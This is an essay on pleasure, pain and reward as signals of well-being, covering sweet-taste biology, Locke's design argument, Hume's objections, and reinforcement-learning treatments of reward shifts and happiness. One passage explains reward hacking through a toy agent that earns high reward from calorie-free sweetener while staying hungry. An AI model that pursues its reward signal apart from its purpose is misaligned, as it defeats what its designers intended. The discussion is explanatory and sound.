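# Pleasure, Pain and Reward as Signals of Well-Being: Locke's Design Argument and the Problem of Mistaking the Signal for What It Tracks

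## What is a hedonic signal, and what is it supposed to track?

A hedonic signal is a pleasant or unpleasant feeling considered as information about something beyond itself, or as a motive towards it. A toothache suggests decay, and enjoyment of a meal suggests that the food is doing some good. The signal's target is what it is supposed to track. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that God had wisely attached pleasure and pain to our experiences to move us to act and to warn us of harm. Biologists now credit natural selection with much of what Locke credited to God, and computer scientists train machines with a numerical reward that plays a similar role. In each case, we have to specify the target before we can judge how well the signal tracks it.

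Sweetness is a convenient first example because biologists understand much of its mechanism and chemists can produce the taste without sugar.

### Sweetness with and without sugar

When someone drinks sugared water, sugar molecules attach to a receptor on the tongue, a pair of proteins named TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, and the drink tastes sweet. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (Cornut, Belloir and colleagues, 2026) describes sweet taste as information about the carbohydrate energy in food. But the same receptor responds to every compound that people perceive as sweet, including some amino acids, a few plant proteins and various manufactured sweeteners. One of these sweeteners, sucralose, is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar and supplies no calories.

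Sucralose is a sugar molecule with chlorine added. In *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) imaged it in a cleft of the receptor's TAS1R2 subunit, which closes around it. They think natural sugars probably bind in much the same way. So the sweetness of a sugared drink and that of a calorie-free one made with sucralose have nearly the same immediate cause at the tongue, but the drinks differ in what happens after they are swallowed.

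Part of that difference reaches the brain too. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, ran sugars and sweeteners through the upper intestine of anaesthetised mice while recording from the vagus nerve, which connects gut and brain. Both made the nerve fire, but sugar did so through the chemical messenger glutamate and sucralose through a different one. The mice's preference for sugar over sweetener depended on the glutamate route. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* makes a stronger claim, that sweeteners do not activate the gut–brain sugar circuit at all and so create no preference. The two accounts are compatible if the vagus nerve carries several kinds of signal and only the sugar signal creates a preference. In either case, the correction takes time. *Learning of food preferences* describes mice that at first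 drank similar amounts of solutions of glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end of a 48-hour test.

Taste is therefore a proxy for energy, which the animal cannot measure immediately. If the link between taste and energy is partly learned, a diet full of nonnutritive sweeteners might weaken it. This is plausible, but *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* finds that the evidence comes mostly from animal experiments, with little from people.

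### From the drink to the body's need

Sweetness is a sensory quality, like redness. The hedonic signal is its pleasantness, and the two can vary separately. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes an experiment in which the physiologist Michel Cabanac had fasting participants smell orange syrup repeatedly over an hour, and they kept rating it as pleasant. After they drank 100 grams of glucose in water, their ratings of the same syrup fell steeply. Cabanac found related shifts for taste and temperature, and coined the word "alliesthesia" for the way pleasantness depends on the state of the body. Pleasantness therefore carries some information about what a person needs, while sweetness alone carries information only about what they are tasting.

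Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this idea into a formula. The body has variables such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value, its setpoint. Let $H$ be the body's present state and let the "drive" $D(H)$ be its distance from the setpoints. Food changes the state by some amount $K$. Its rewarding value is the reduction in drive:

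$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

The same food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, as in Cabanac's experiment. But digestion is slow, and an animal must learn from what it eats before the food has had its effect. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the animal estimates this effect, $K$, from taste and smell, and computes the reward from the estimate. On their account, saccharin attracts animals because its taste makes the estimate too high.

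An older experiment they discuss supports the split. Thirsty animals learned to work a key for water. The experimenters then disabled that key and offered a new one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. Only the first group started using the new key, although water relieves thirst by either route. When the experimenters divided the water between mouth and stomach, the total amount determined when the animals stopped, regardless of the route. For sugar, however, the estimate seems to draw on more than the mouth. Buchanan and colleagues cite experiments in which glucose infused into the intestine, bypassing the tongue, produced a strong preference.

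### Fitness and well-being

A biologist may look beyond bodily need and say that the pleasure of sugar is "for" fitness, meaning expected success in leaving descendants or copies of one's genes. Eating when hungry usually serves both health and fitness, but the two can diverge. A mother who draws down her own reserves to feed an infant serves fitness but does her body some harm, and a couple who use contraception keep the pleasure of sex and their health while producing no descendants. Sweetness can also be an accurate sign of energy but a poor guide to health. Wang and colleagues describe a sweet-taste system that evolved to favour energy-dense food and now encourages people to eat too much of it, which contributes to obesity and type 2 diabetes.

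Well-being, by contrast, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into the usual three kinds. This division goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it "now-standard", although it argues for a different one.

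Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good for someone in itself and only pain is bad. A hedonist counts the enjoyment of the calorie-free drink as a gain for the drinker regardless of what the drink contains, and then asks what pleasures and pains will follow.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. A drink sweetened with sucralose gives her what she wants if she wants sweetness without the calories, but not if she wants real sugar, even if she never notices the difference.

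According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The lists vary, but they commonly include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and often pleasure. The drink then matters because it can give a person more or less of the things on the list.

The claim that pleasure tracks what is good can mean several things, depending on the target and the circumstances. A signal tracks a target if it varies reliably with it across a stated range of circumstances. If the target is a molecule that activates the receptor, the sweetness of sucralose involves no error, because such a molecule is present. If the target is energy, sweetness tracks it well among ripe and unripe fruit but poorly in a supermarket. If the target is present bodily need, we have to consider both how pleasant the drink is and how hungry the drinker is. Tracking also depends on the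 species. Sweetness hardly exists as a signal for cats, which have a non-functional gene for TAS1R2 and, as Cornut and colleagues note, show no preference for carbohydrates.

Whether pleasure can be a false signal of well-being depends on what well-being is. For a hedonist, present pleasure can't be a false signal of present well-being, because it is that well-being, or the pleasant part of it. It can still mislead about next week. A desire theorist can say that a pleasant drink made the drinker's day worse, for instance if she was fasting and someone tricked her into breaking the fast. So when a critic says that pleasure is unreliable because sucralose tastes sweet without supplying calories, and a defender answers that the drink was enjoyable and therefore good, they may agree about the drink and disagree only about what well-being is.

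### Three jobs a feeling can do

The word "signal" is a second source of ambiguity. A feeling can be evidence that something good is present, a motive to pursue that thing, or part of the good itself. The pleasantness of a sweet drink may be all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

A pleasant taste can be evidence of energy, a motive to keep drinking, and perhaps good in itself, but these roles can occur separately. Once a drinker knows that her glass contains sucralose, its pleasant taste is no longer evidence of energy for her, yet she may want another sip just as much. A dieter who detects sugar in her tea has the evidence but puts the cup down. If pleasure is good in itself, enjoying a calorie-free drink is good even for someone who needs nothing and draws no conclusion from the taste.

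Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, finds a similar division in the brain. She describes pleasure as both a marker and a motivator, and draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between "wanting", which drives an animal to seek something, and "liking", its positive response when it gets it. Rats on drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in wanting, stop seeking food and even stop eating what is in front of them, but they show normal liking reactions when an experimenter puts sweet food in their mouths. In drug addiction, wanting grows while liking usually shrinks. Sizer treats both systems as fallible, since people crave sweet and fatty foods that harm them.

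Philosophers have built a theory on each of the last two jobs, and Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, distinguishes them. Psychological hedonism is a theory of motive, on which all intentional action ultimately aims at pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Hedonism about welfare is a theory of what the good consists of, on which a life goes well if and only if the person experiences it as agreeable. Sumner separates both from ethical hedonism, the claim that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. One can accept any of these theories and still doubt that a particular pleasure is good evidence of anything.

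### Reward in a learning machine

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science in which an agent (a program, perhaps controlling a robot) learns by trying things out. At each step it is in some state, meaning its situation as far as the choice before it is concerned. It takes an action, receives a number, the reward, and passes to a new state. A policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The aim of learning is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

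$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Keramati and Gutkin's formula can be applied to the sweet drink. Suppose a simulated animal is 4 units of energy short, its drive equals the shortfall, and a portion of sugar makes up all 4. There are three steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the animal eats at once, it earns rewards of 4, 0 and 0, for a return of 4. If it waits until the third step, it earns 0, 0 and 4, for a return of $0.9^2 \times 4 = 3.24$. Eating at once earns the higher return, and the animal also spends less time hungry.

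Keramati and Gutkin prove that this agreement holds generally in their model whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. The policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of departures from the setpoint. Without discounting, the agreement fails. Both policies would score 4, because total reward depends only on where the body starts and ends, so a long spell of hunger would not lower the total as long as a meal came at the end.

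A value function is an estimate of the return that will follow from a given state. Under the waiting policy, the correct values at the three steps are 3.24, 3.6 and 4, rising as the meal comes nearer. Each equals the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the next value. The agent has to learn these values. If it expects 0 at the last step and receives 4, the error is 4, and a typical learning rule moves the estimate part of the way, say half, to 2. At the next meal the error is 2, and the estimate rises to 3. The agent updates its estimate for each earlier step using the estimate for the step that follows.

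If sucralose replaces the sugar and taste still estimates a gain of 4 when the true gain is 0, the agent receives a reward of 4 for its first drink. The shortfall remains, so it can drink twice more for the same reward each time. Its discounted return is $4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84$, well over twice the return from sugar, yet it is as hungry as when it started. The proof does not cover this case because, as Keramati and Gutkin say, it requires an unbiased estimate of the food's effect. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on a specified reward without achieving the reward's purpose. The mice that turned to glucose within two days evidently had a means of correction that this toy agent lacks.

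The comparison with feeling is exact on one point. A scalar, a single quantity that can be higher or lower, changes what the learner does next, whether the learner is a mouse or a program. It is an additional assumption that the learner feels anything. The calculations above can be done with pencil and paper, and no term in them stands for an experience. This distinction is easy to miss because psychologists, as Sizer observes, often use "pleasure" and "reward" as synonyms.

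Even people may learn from a reward without feeling pleasure. Sizer cites a study of recovering drug users who could choose between infusions of saline and very low-dose cocaine. They reported no difference between the two and believed both were saline, yet they chose the cocaine far more often. Perhaps they felt something too faint to report. Taken at face value, though, the result shows that an outcome can shape a person's choices without any pleasure the person notices, so learning from reward does not settle whether a machine feels anything.

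## What did Locke argue about the purpose of pleasure and pain?

Locke makes his argument in Book II, chapter 7, sections 3 to 6 of *An essay concerning human understanding*, the 1689 book in which he traced all our ideas to experience. He uses "pleasure" and "pain" for whatever delights or troubles us in body or mind, so satisfaction and anguish count as well as a sweet taste or a toothache. He thinks one or the other accompanies almost every idea we have, and he wants to explain why God arranged things this way.

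### Work, warning and disappointment

Locke's first answer is that feelings prompt us to act. We can move our limbs and direct our thoughts, but if no sensation or thought brought any delight, he argues, we would have no reason to prefer one thought or action to another, or motion to rest. Even with understanding and will, a man would be "a very idle, inactive creature". Locke concludes that God attached pleasure to various objects in various degrees. The degrees matter because a person who found everything equally delightful would be no better able to choose.

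This is an argument about motive, and II.vii.3, taken alone, gives no reason to think that pleasure tracks anything. If God had attached a creature's pleasures to objects at random, it would be just as busy as we are, even if its activity did it no good. Locke also assumes that only a feeling can give us a reason to prefer one thing to another, which anyone who believes that people can act from duty alone will deny.

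Locke's second answer, in II.vii.4, introduces the idea that pain tracks harm. He says pain moves us as effectively as pleasure does, and that the same object often produces both. Warmth is agreeable, for example, but a little more of it is torment, and even light, which he considers the most pleasant of all the things we sense, hurts when there is too much of it. Locke argues that God attached pain to many things that would harm our bodies, as a warning to withdraw. He thinks God wanted to preserve every organ in working order, not merely to keep us alive, so the pain comes before the organ is beyond repair.

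Locke gives a third purpose in II.vii.5. He thinks God made every earthly enjoyment leave us somewhat dissatisfied so that we would look for complete happiness in him. In II.vii.6, Locke adds that reflecting on these purposes gives us a proper sense of God's wisdom and goodness. But he could explain satisfying pleasures as God's kindness and disappointing ones as God drawing us on to something better, so it is hard to see what pattern of enjoyment he would have counted against design. The first purpose alone would also lead us to expect lasting dissatisfaction, because a fully satisfied creature would stop acting.

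### The evidence from light and temperature

The warning argument is the strongest of the three because Locke offers evidence that could have come out otherwise. He compares four conditions:

| Condition | Does it damage the organ or body? | Does it hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong light | Yes | Yes |
| Complete darkness | No | No |
| Excessive heat | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive cold | Yes | Yes |

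This is a small test of covariation, of whether pain comes and goes with harm. The hypothesis that pain follows damage fits all four cases: bright light, great heat, cold and total darkness. The cases are well chosen because together they exclude some simpler explanations. Pain can't just follow strong stimulation, because cold hurts and, on Locke's physics, cold is too little motion in the body's imperceptible parts. Nor can it follow every extreme, because total darkness doesn't hurt.

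The absence of pain in darkness fits Locke's account, at least if pain is meant to signal the condition of the eye. Darkness doesn't harm the eye, but it is dangerous to someone walking near a cliff, and it causes no pain then either.

Locke also claims that the pain of bright light is well timed. To be a useful warning, the pain must begin at a lower intensity than the one that does lasting damage, with enough of a gap for the person to look away. But if it began far below that intensity, ordinary daylight would hurt. Locke gives no measurements, so his evidence is the common experience of squinting at the sun and keeping one's sight.

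The whole argument can be set out as follows:

1. Pain accompanies many of the things that damage the body, and it is absent in comparable cases where there is no damage.
2. The pain usually comes early enough for us to withdraw.
3. This arrangement helps to preserve us, and chance is a poor explanation of it.
4. So a wise maker who wished us well arranged it.

Locke does not state the third premise in II.vii. He speaks of our Maker from the start and says only that the arrangement gives us a new occasion to admire him, so one could read these paragraphs as explaining pain to people who already believe in God. But to support belief in God's wisdom and goodness, the paragraphs need something like the third premise. Natural selection now offers an explanation of the fit that is neither chance nor design.

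A miss (a harm without its signal, such as a poison that tastes pleasant) or a false alarm (a signal without the harm it indicates) would count against the first premise. Pain that arrived only after the damage was done would count against the second. A single case wouldn't refute Locke, since he claims only that God attached pain to "many things". But then the argument depends on how many, and he gives four examples that he picked himself, all involving an immediate effect on the senses or the body's warmth. A fair test would start from a list of harms, including slow diseases, compiled without regard to whether they hurt.

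Locke had trained in medicine and knew of cases where pain was a less reliable guide. Later in the book he describes a man with gout who wants to be rid of the pain in his feet but leaves it alone because he fears that easing it will drive the disease to a more vital part. The medical theory is obsolete, but in using the example Locke concedes that the wish to escape pain can point towards greater harm. Descartes had made a similar concession about patients with dropsy, who feel thirsty even when drinking will make them worse.

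### Arguing to a good maker, and from one

So far the argument goes from the feelings to their maker. One can also argue in reverse that a good maker would not have given us misleading feelings, so we can trust them even where nobody has checked. Either inference may be reasonable by itself, but using each to support the other is circular.

A hypothetical physician lists 100 hazards and examines 10 of them, judging the damage each does without relying on how the hazard feels. She finds that 9 of the 10 hurt. She concludes that a good maker designed pain, and then, from the maker's goodness, that the other 90 hazards hurt too. Her argument isn't circular yet, though simple extrapolation would have given her a more modest guess about the 90. It becomes circular if she then claims that 99 of the 100 hazards hurt and treats this close fit as powerful evidence of a good maker, because she has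 observed only 10 hazards and inferred the other 90 from the maker's goodness. She would make the same mistake if she found a painless hazard, decided that a good maker must have had some hidden reason for it, and stopped counting it as an exception.

Locke does not do this with light and temperature. People know, without relying on pain, that strong light injures eyes, because they have seen injured eyes. He also thought he had other arguments for God's existence. Zorzi (2024), in *Natural Teleology in John Locke's Ethics*, cites a passage in Book IV of the *Essay* where Locke infers from what we find in our own constitution that a superior being created us. If that argument works without assuming that our pains are accurate, Locke can use its conclusion to support their accuracy.

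But to support the reliability of pain, the maker has to be good as well as superior, because a powerful maker who was indifferent to us might have attached pain to anything. Zorzi also quotes a passage in which Locke considers a weak creature who depends on a maker "perfectly wise and good", but Locke includes that goodness in the idea he starts from and uses it to derive our duty to obey. His early *Essays on the Law of Nature* does contain an argument from observation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* reconstructs it, the world is too regular and beautiful to be the result of chance, so a creative will with the power to give us great joy or great pain must have produced it. This supplies the premise missing from II.vii, but it doesn't show whether the creator prefers to give us joy or pain. It would also be circular to use the maker to prove that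 pain fits harm if that fit is part of the regularity used to prove the maker exists.

### Pleasure as the measure of good

In the warning argument, harm is damage to the body, and pain is a sign of it. But later in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (II.xx.2), Locke defines good and evil by pleasure and pain. A thing is good if it tends to cause or increase pleasure or to lessen pain, or if it brings us some other good or protects us from an evil. Evil is the reverse. In the next chapter, he says that only pleasure and pain are "properly" good or bad, and that other things count as good or bad because they bring pleasure or pain later.

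The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* illustrates an obvious problem with defining good as whatever tends to cause pleasure. If a woman named Smith enjoys breaking promises, then breaking them seems to be good for her. Defining evil as whatever tends to cause pain creates a different problem for II.vii. The claim that pain warns us of evil was interesting when evil meant a damaged eye, but under this definition it may mean only that pain accompanies the things that cause it.

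### Uneasiness and the will

Locke also changed his mind about how feelings move us. In the first edition of the Essay he assumed, as he thought nearly everyone did, that the will follows the greater good in view. In the second edition, of 1694, he rewrote the chapter on power (II.xxi) and argued that some present "uneasiness" determines the will. He used the word for any pain of body or disquiet of mind, including the discomfort of wanting something one lacks. He says in the preface that this chapter is the only place where he had changed his opinion.

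Locke gives several reasons to think that a good we merely contemplate doesn't move us until we feel uneasy without it. A poor man may agree that plenty is better than poverty, but he will do nothing about it as long as he is content. A drunkard sees that he is losing his health and his estate, admits that these are worth far more than a glass of wine, and resolves to stop. But at his usual drinking hour he misses his companions and goes to the tavern. Locke also argues that if the greater good in view determined the will, anyone who thought eternal joy in heaven even possible would pursue it constantly, since nothing on earth could outweigh it. Many people who believe in heaven don't pursue it that way.

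Locke's claim that uneasiness moves the will revises II.vii.3, where delight was enough to rouse us, and gives him a new design argument. God, knowing what moves the will, gave us hunger, thirst and other recurring desires to preserve individuals and continue the species. These two ends can conflict, as they do for a nursing mother. If merely thinking about them had been enough to make us act, Locke says, we would have had none of these natural pains, and perhaps little or no pain at all. Hume later objected that a reduction in pleasure could have moved us to act just as well.

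The new account also makes the feelings look like a rougher guide. The most pressing uneasiness that we think we can remove usually determines what we do, whether or not it concerns what matters most. This would preserve us only if the strength of each uneasiness were roughly proportional to what was at stake, and the drunkard's thirst is not. Locke adds that many of our desires, such as the itch for honour or riches, come from fashion, example and education. The design argument gives us no reason to trust these desires, because they were not part of our original design.

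The drunkard acts badly even though he judges correctly. Locke thinks that in other cases the judgement itself is wrong, but only about the future. A present pleasure or pain is exactly as great as it feels, so if our actions had no consequences we would always choose the best. We err because nearby pleasures seem larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. Locke thinks nobody would drink if the headache came as soon as a man put down his glass.

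Suppose the wine gives 5 units of pleasure tonight and the headache will bring 8 units of pain tomorrow. Someone who halves the weight of anything a day away compares 5 with 4 and drinks. In reinforcement learning, this would be a discount factor of 0.5, which the designer sets as part of the problem. Locke considers it a mistake, because when tomorrow comes the headache will bring the full 8 units of pain. He treats doubt about whether the headache will come as a separate matter. He thinks people also misjudge when they overlook consequences, or when they settle for modest contentment and conclude that they need nothing more.

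Locke says people can correct some of this by pausing before they act on a desire and by retraining their tastes. He says, for example, that people may neglect bread or tobacco that would be good for their health because they dislike it, but if reason persuades them to try it, habit can help them come to enjoy it. Tobacco is in fact harmful, so the initial dislike of it was the better guide.

### The eye and the wine

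Locke's two standards conflict in his story about a patient with sore eyes. The physician tells the patient that if he takes more pleasure in wine than in the use of his sight, wine is good for him, and if he prefers seeing, it is bad. Locke calls this "a right answer". Yet in II.vii.4 the eye is his main example of an organ that God protects with pain because he wants it kept in perfect order. By that standard the patient should look after his eyes, but by the standard of pleasure he should do so only if he prefers seeing to wine.

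Scholars have mostly argued about a related problem, which is how Locke's hedonism fits with his belief in natural law, a set of rules for conduct that God made and reason can discover. Their solutions also apply here, because both problems involve one standard set by God's purposes and another set by pleasure. Some scholars think the problem has no solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Aaron, who found two competing theories in Locke's thought, and reports that others regard natural law as a relic of his early work. This reading is simple, but it implies that Locke was careless about a subject he cared about deeply. He never said that the two views conflicted, and he held both early and late in his career.

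John Colman and Stephen Darwall give the two standards different roles. On their reading, reason and God's authority determine what we ought to do, and pleasure and pain motivate us to do it. Applied to the eye, this would make God's purpose the standard and pain the motive, which fits II.vii very well. But this reading requires II.xx.2 to be mainly about motivation, and the passage does not read that way. Locke says there what makes things good, and goes on to say that pleasure is what is good "properly".

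Locke can also be read as a hedonist who treats preservation as a means to pleasure. On this reading, a healthy eye is good because of the pleasures it will bring and the pains it will prevent. The pain of a burn is bad in itself and also a sign of worse pain to come, and Locke's design argument says that God made present feelings fairly good predictors of later ones. The argument is then no longer empty, because present pain could have been a poor predictor. This reading also fits Locke's claim that wrong judgement always concerns the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses his remark that we should suit our desires to the "true intrinsic good" in things, and gives bitter medicine as an example. A hedonist can take this good to be everything the medicine will eventually do for us, although "intrinsic" is an odd word for such effects.

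This reading probably keeps more of what Locke wrote than the others do, but it treats preserving our organs as usually sensible for its later benefits, not as a purpose in its own right. West (2012) makes a related case about natural law in *The Ground of Locke's Law of Nature*. He thinks Locke grounded natural law in the conditions of human happiness and not in self-preservation, though he admits that this is far from obvious on the surface of Locke's writings. Followers of the political philosopher Leo Strauss hold nearly the opposite view, that Locke built on self-preservation as Hobbes had. They can easily explain the warning argument but have more trouble with the physician.

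Zorzi tries to show that the two standards coincide. He relies mainly on II.vii.5, which says that God fitted our feelings to the world so that no created thing would satisfy us completely and we would seek our highest good in him. In an essay of 1692, Locke wrote that the greatest and most lasting pleasures are those of the soul, such as the pleasure of giving up a meal to save a starving man, which returns whenever the giver thinks of it. So a person who pursued the greatest pleasure with a clear view of the future would end up doing what God made him for. Zorzi also points out that when Locke introduces the variety of human tastes, he is supposing that there is no life after this one, which he thinks is false. The philosopher D. C. Schindler reads the same passage differently, and concludes that for Locke divine law adds moral requirements from outside, with no connection to what is desirable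 in the things themselves.

Zorzi's reading depends heavily on Locke's religious beliefs. Without a next life, or a God who arranged for virtue to be the greatest pleasure, nothing guarantees that the most pleasant life is the one God intended. Driscoll (2026), in *Locke Account of Reason and Happiness*, objects that even with these beliefs, Zorzi says little about real differences between people and what they mean for happiness on earth. The physician's answer illustrates these differences. Two patients may have equally sore eyes, so that the pain warns both of the same damage, but one may love reading while the other cares only for wine.

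## Why does a warning have to hurt?

Locke thought God used pain to make us look away from strong light before it ruins our eyes. But it isn't obvious that a warning has to hurt. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, raised this objection in Part XI of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. His sceptical character, Philo, lists four features of the world that seem to cause most of its misery and that a good maker could apparently have done without. The first is the use of pain to move animals to action.

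### Less pleasure instead of pain

Philo thinks a drop in pleasure would be warning enough. An animal could enjoy itself all the time, and its enjoyment would fall when it needed food, water or rest, until it found them. People pursue pleasure as eagerly as they avoid pain, he says, or at least a maker could have given them that nature. Animals can also go an hour without pain, so they could presumably go without it forever. And he argues that producing pain takes a special arrangement of the organs, as sight and hearing do, so the maker included it deliberately.

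Philo's remark about the hour is weak, since a useful smoke alarm can also stay silent for an hour. His examples of thirst, hunger and weariness also favor his argument, because they come on slowly and an animal that takes a while to respond loses little. It is less obvious that a dip in enjoyment would get someone's hand off a hot stove in time.

The French philosopher Pierre Bayle had already suggested that God could keep a child away from a fire by giving the child more pleasure the farther it stood from the flames. Leibniz, who replied in 1710, agreed that people might not need pain to warn them of danger, but he doubted that Bayle's method could work for every danger without a miracle. If a room contains a fire, a knife and a steep staircase, for example, the child's pleasure has to depend on its distance from all three. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering similarly argues that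 a body can avoid a harmful thing more easily if that thing hurts than if everything else feels better. Philo's version mostly avoids this problem, because his animals are content by default and only the harmful thing has to change that.

Leibniz thought it more natural for something harmful up close to cause a foreboding a little farther off, and he observed that this foreboding usually falls short of pain. In his view, then, pain mostly comes after we have run into the harm, as a penalty and a warning not to do it again. Locke's account of the eye is nearly the reverse, since the pain comes before the damage. Locke's account seems right about glare, which hurts before it blinds, and Leibniz's about a knife, which hurts only when it has already cut.

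Philo has a separate objection that would hold even if pain were indispensable. He allows that the world's misery may be consistent with a good maker, but denies that we can infer a good maker from such a world: "The consistence is not absolutely denied, only the inference." Someone who had solid proof of the maker's goodness before seeing the world might be surprised by the misery in it, but he could keep his belief, because he knows that the maker may have reasons he can't understand. Someone who has to infer the maker's character from the world may be just as ignorant of those reasons, but he can't use his ignorance as evidence that they are good.

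Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a good maker had a 1 in 100 chance of producing our mixture of pleasures and pains, and an indifferent cause had a 1 in 10 chance. The mixture would then be consistent with a good maker, but as evidence it would favor the indifferent cause by a factor of ten. Philo considers four hypotheses about the first cause (that it is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither) and concludes that "neither" is by far the most probable.

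So even if Locke can prove God's goodness in some other way, the usefulness of pain gives him no further reason to admire that goodness, unless pain is more useful than we would expect from an indifferent cause.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Philo's proposal has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. Suppose a simulated animal receives a reward of −8 at each step when its hand is on a stove and 0 at every other step. Now add 10 to every reward. The animal receives 2 when its hand is on the stove and 10 otherwise, so its reward is always positive and a burn only makes it smaller.

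Whether this changes what the animal does depends on whether its task can end. In an endless task with discount factor $\gamma$, adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the return to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(r_t+c)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t+\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

because $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The extra term doesn't depend on anything the agent does. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=10$, the gain is 100. An animal that touches the stove once and then withdraws for good had a return of −8 and now has 92, and one that leaves its hand there forever had −80 and now has 20. Withdrawing is better by 72 in both versions.

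Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the same argument for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, $T$. Adding $c$ to every reward raises the agent's total by $Tc$ whatever it does. He notes a rare exception, in which a robot displays its reward to an engineer who smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones. The shift then changes the robot's surroundings and perhaps its behaviour.

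If the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts, adding a constant to every reward can reverse a decision. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the other lasts three steps with a reward of 0 at each. Without discounting, the totals are 1 and 0, so the short option is better. After we add 1 to each reward, the short option has a total of 2 and the long one has 3, because the constant acts as a bonus for each step the task continues. A designer can restore the original choice by also adding 1 to the short option for each of the two steps it misses, which brings its total to 4.

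Real animals can die, so this second case is the relevant one for Philo. His animals would probably be more attached to staying alive than real animals are. That might be good for them, but a parent that risks its life for its young would need a larger pleasure in doing so, or it would stop. So Philo can't just raise every feeling by the same amount. He has to raise some more than others, but nothing in the mathematics suggests that this is impossible.

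### The robot that still yells

These results show that an agent can make choices that avoid harm without any negative numbers, but they don't show that the agent feels better as a result.

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, quoted in Reducing Suffering, tries to design a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys escaping injury, it will look for danger to escape from. If it enjoys feeling safe, it may neglect an accidental injury. Schubert then considers shifting the whole scale so that every feeling is positive to some degree. This avoids the earlier problems, because being injured always feels worse than being healthy. But if the shift changes no behaviour, the injured robot still yells for help and struggles to get its leg repaired. Schubert concludes that its pain doesn't seem to have gone away.

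Philo faces a difficulty if a feeling depends on the job it does in the creature's thinking and behaviour, because a "diminution of pleasure" that makes an animal scream and pull away from a stove would then be pain under another name. If feelings don't depend on that job, a maker could have given us the same behaviour with happier feelings, which strengthens Philo's complaint. The essay on Reducing Suffering, also by Tomasik, takes the first view but allows that different feelings can achieve roughly the same goals. For example, a teacher can get students through a maths test by being entertaining or by threatening to fail them. Using this point, Philo's best reply is probably that his animals would behave a little differently from us, with less panic, and would still survive.

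Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take the shift as a reason not to define happiness as reward. If we add a constant to every reward, the agent faces what is essentially the same problem, so they think it shouldn't become happier. They define happiness at a step as the amount by which things turn out better than the agent expected:

$$\text{happiness}=r_t+\gamma\hat V(\text{new})-\hat V(\text{old})$$

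Here $\hat V$ is the agent's own value estimate, before and after the step. Computer scientists call the whole quantity the temporal difference error, and the agent learns from it. One of their examples is a woman on a plane who gets a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her expectations collapse, so she is unhappy overall.

Once the agent has got used to the constant, all its estimates have risen by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and the constant cancels out because the change in happiness is $c+\gamma c/(1-\gamma)-c/(1-\gamma)=0$. In the stove example, the original animal expects 0 and touches the stove once, so its happiness is $-8+0-0=-8$. The shifted animal expects 100, receives 2 and then expects 100 again, which is discounted to 90, so its happiness is $2+90-100=-8$. On this definition, the animals that Philo wanted to keep in constant enjoyment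 are as unhappy about a burn as real ones.

The definition fits some familiar facts, such as people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Daswani and Leike also tested it on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people made small gambles and reported how happy they felt. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, against 0.59 for a model that only added up the rewards. The researchers call this result inconclusive because people expected to win about nothing on average, so the two models made similar predictions.

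Steady pain is a harder case for the definition. An animal that receives −8 at every step and has learned to expect it has an estimate of −80, so its happiness is $-8-72+80=0$. Someone with constant, fully predictable back pain would likewise be neither happy nor unhappy. Daswani and Leike can say that this person lacks pleasure, which they identify with reward, and they explicitly set aside whether the agent feels anything. But to call the reward *painful* and not just low, we need to know where zero is, and the first step of the invariance argument was that we can put zero anywhere.

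Tomasik considers several ways to distinguish pleasure from pain. One is to call a feeling negative if the agent would rather have nothing than have it. This works for some agents that can end their own lives, since they will try to do so if all their rewards are negative. But he doubts that the difference between pleasure and pain depends on whether a lifespan is adjustable, and he says he would still feel the difference if he knew exactly when he would die. Another proposal, which sounds better, is that pain is what we avoid and pleasure is what we seek. But a program that balances a pole can be described as either seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one, and its behaviour is the same under both descriptions.

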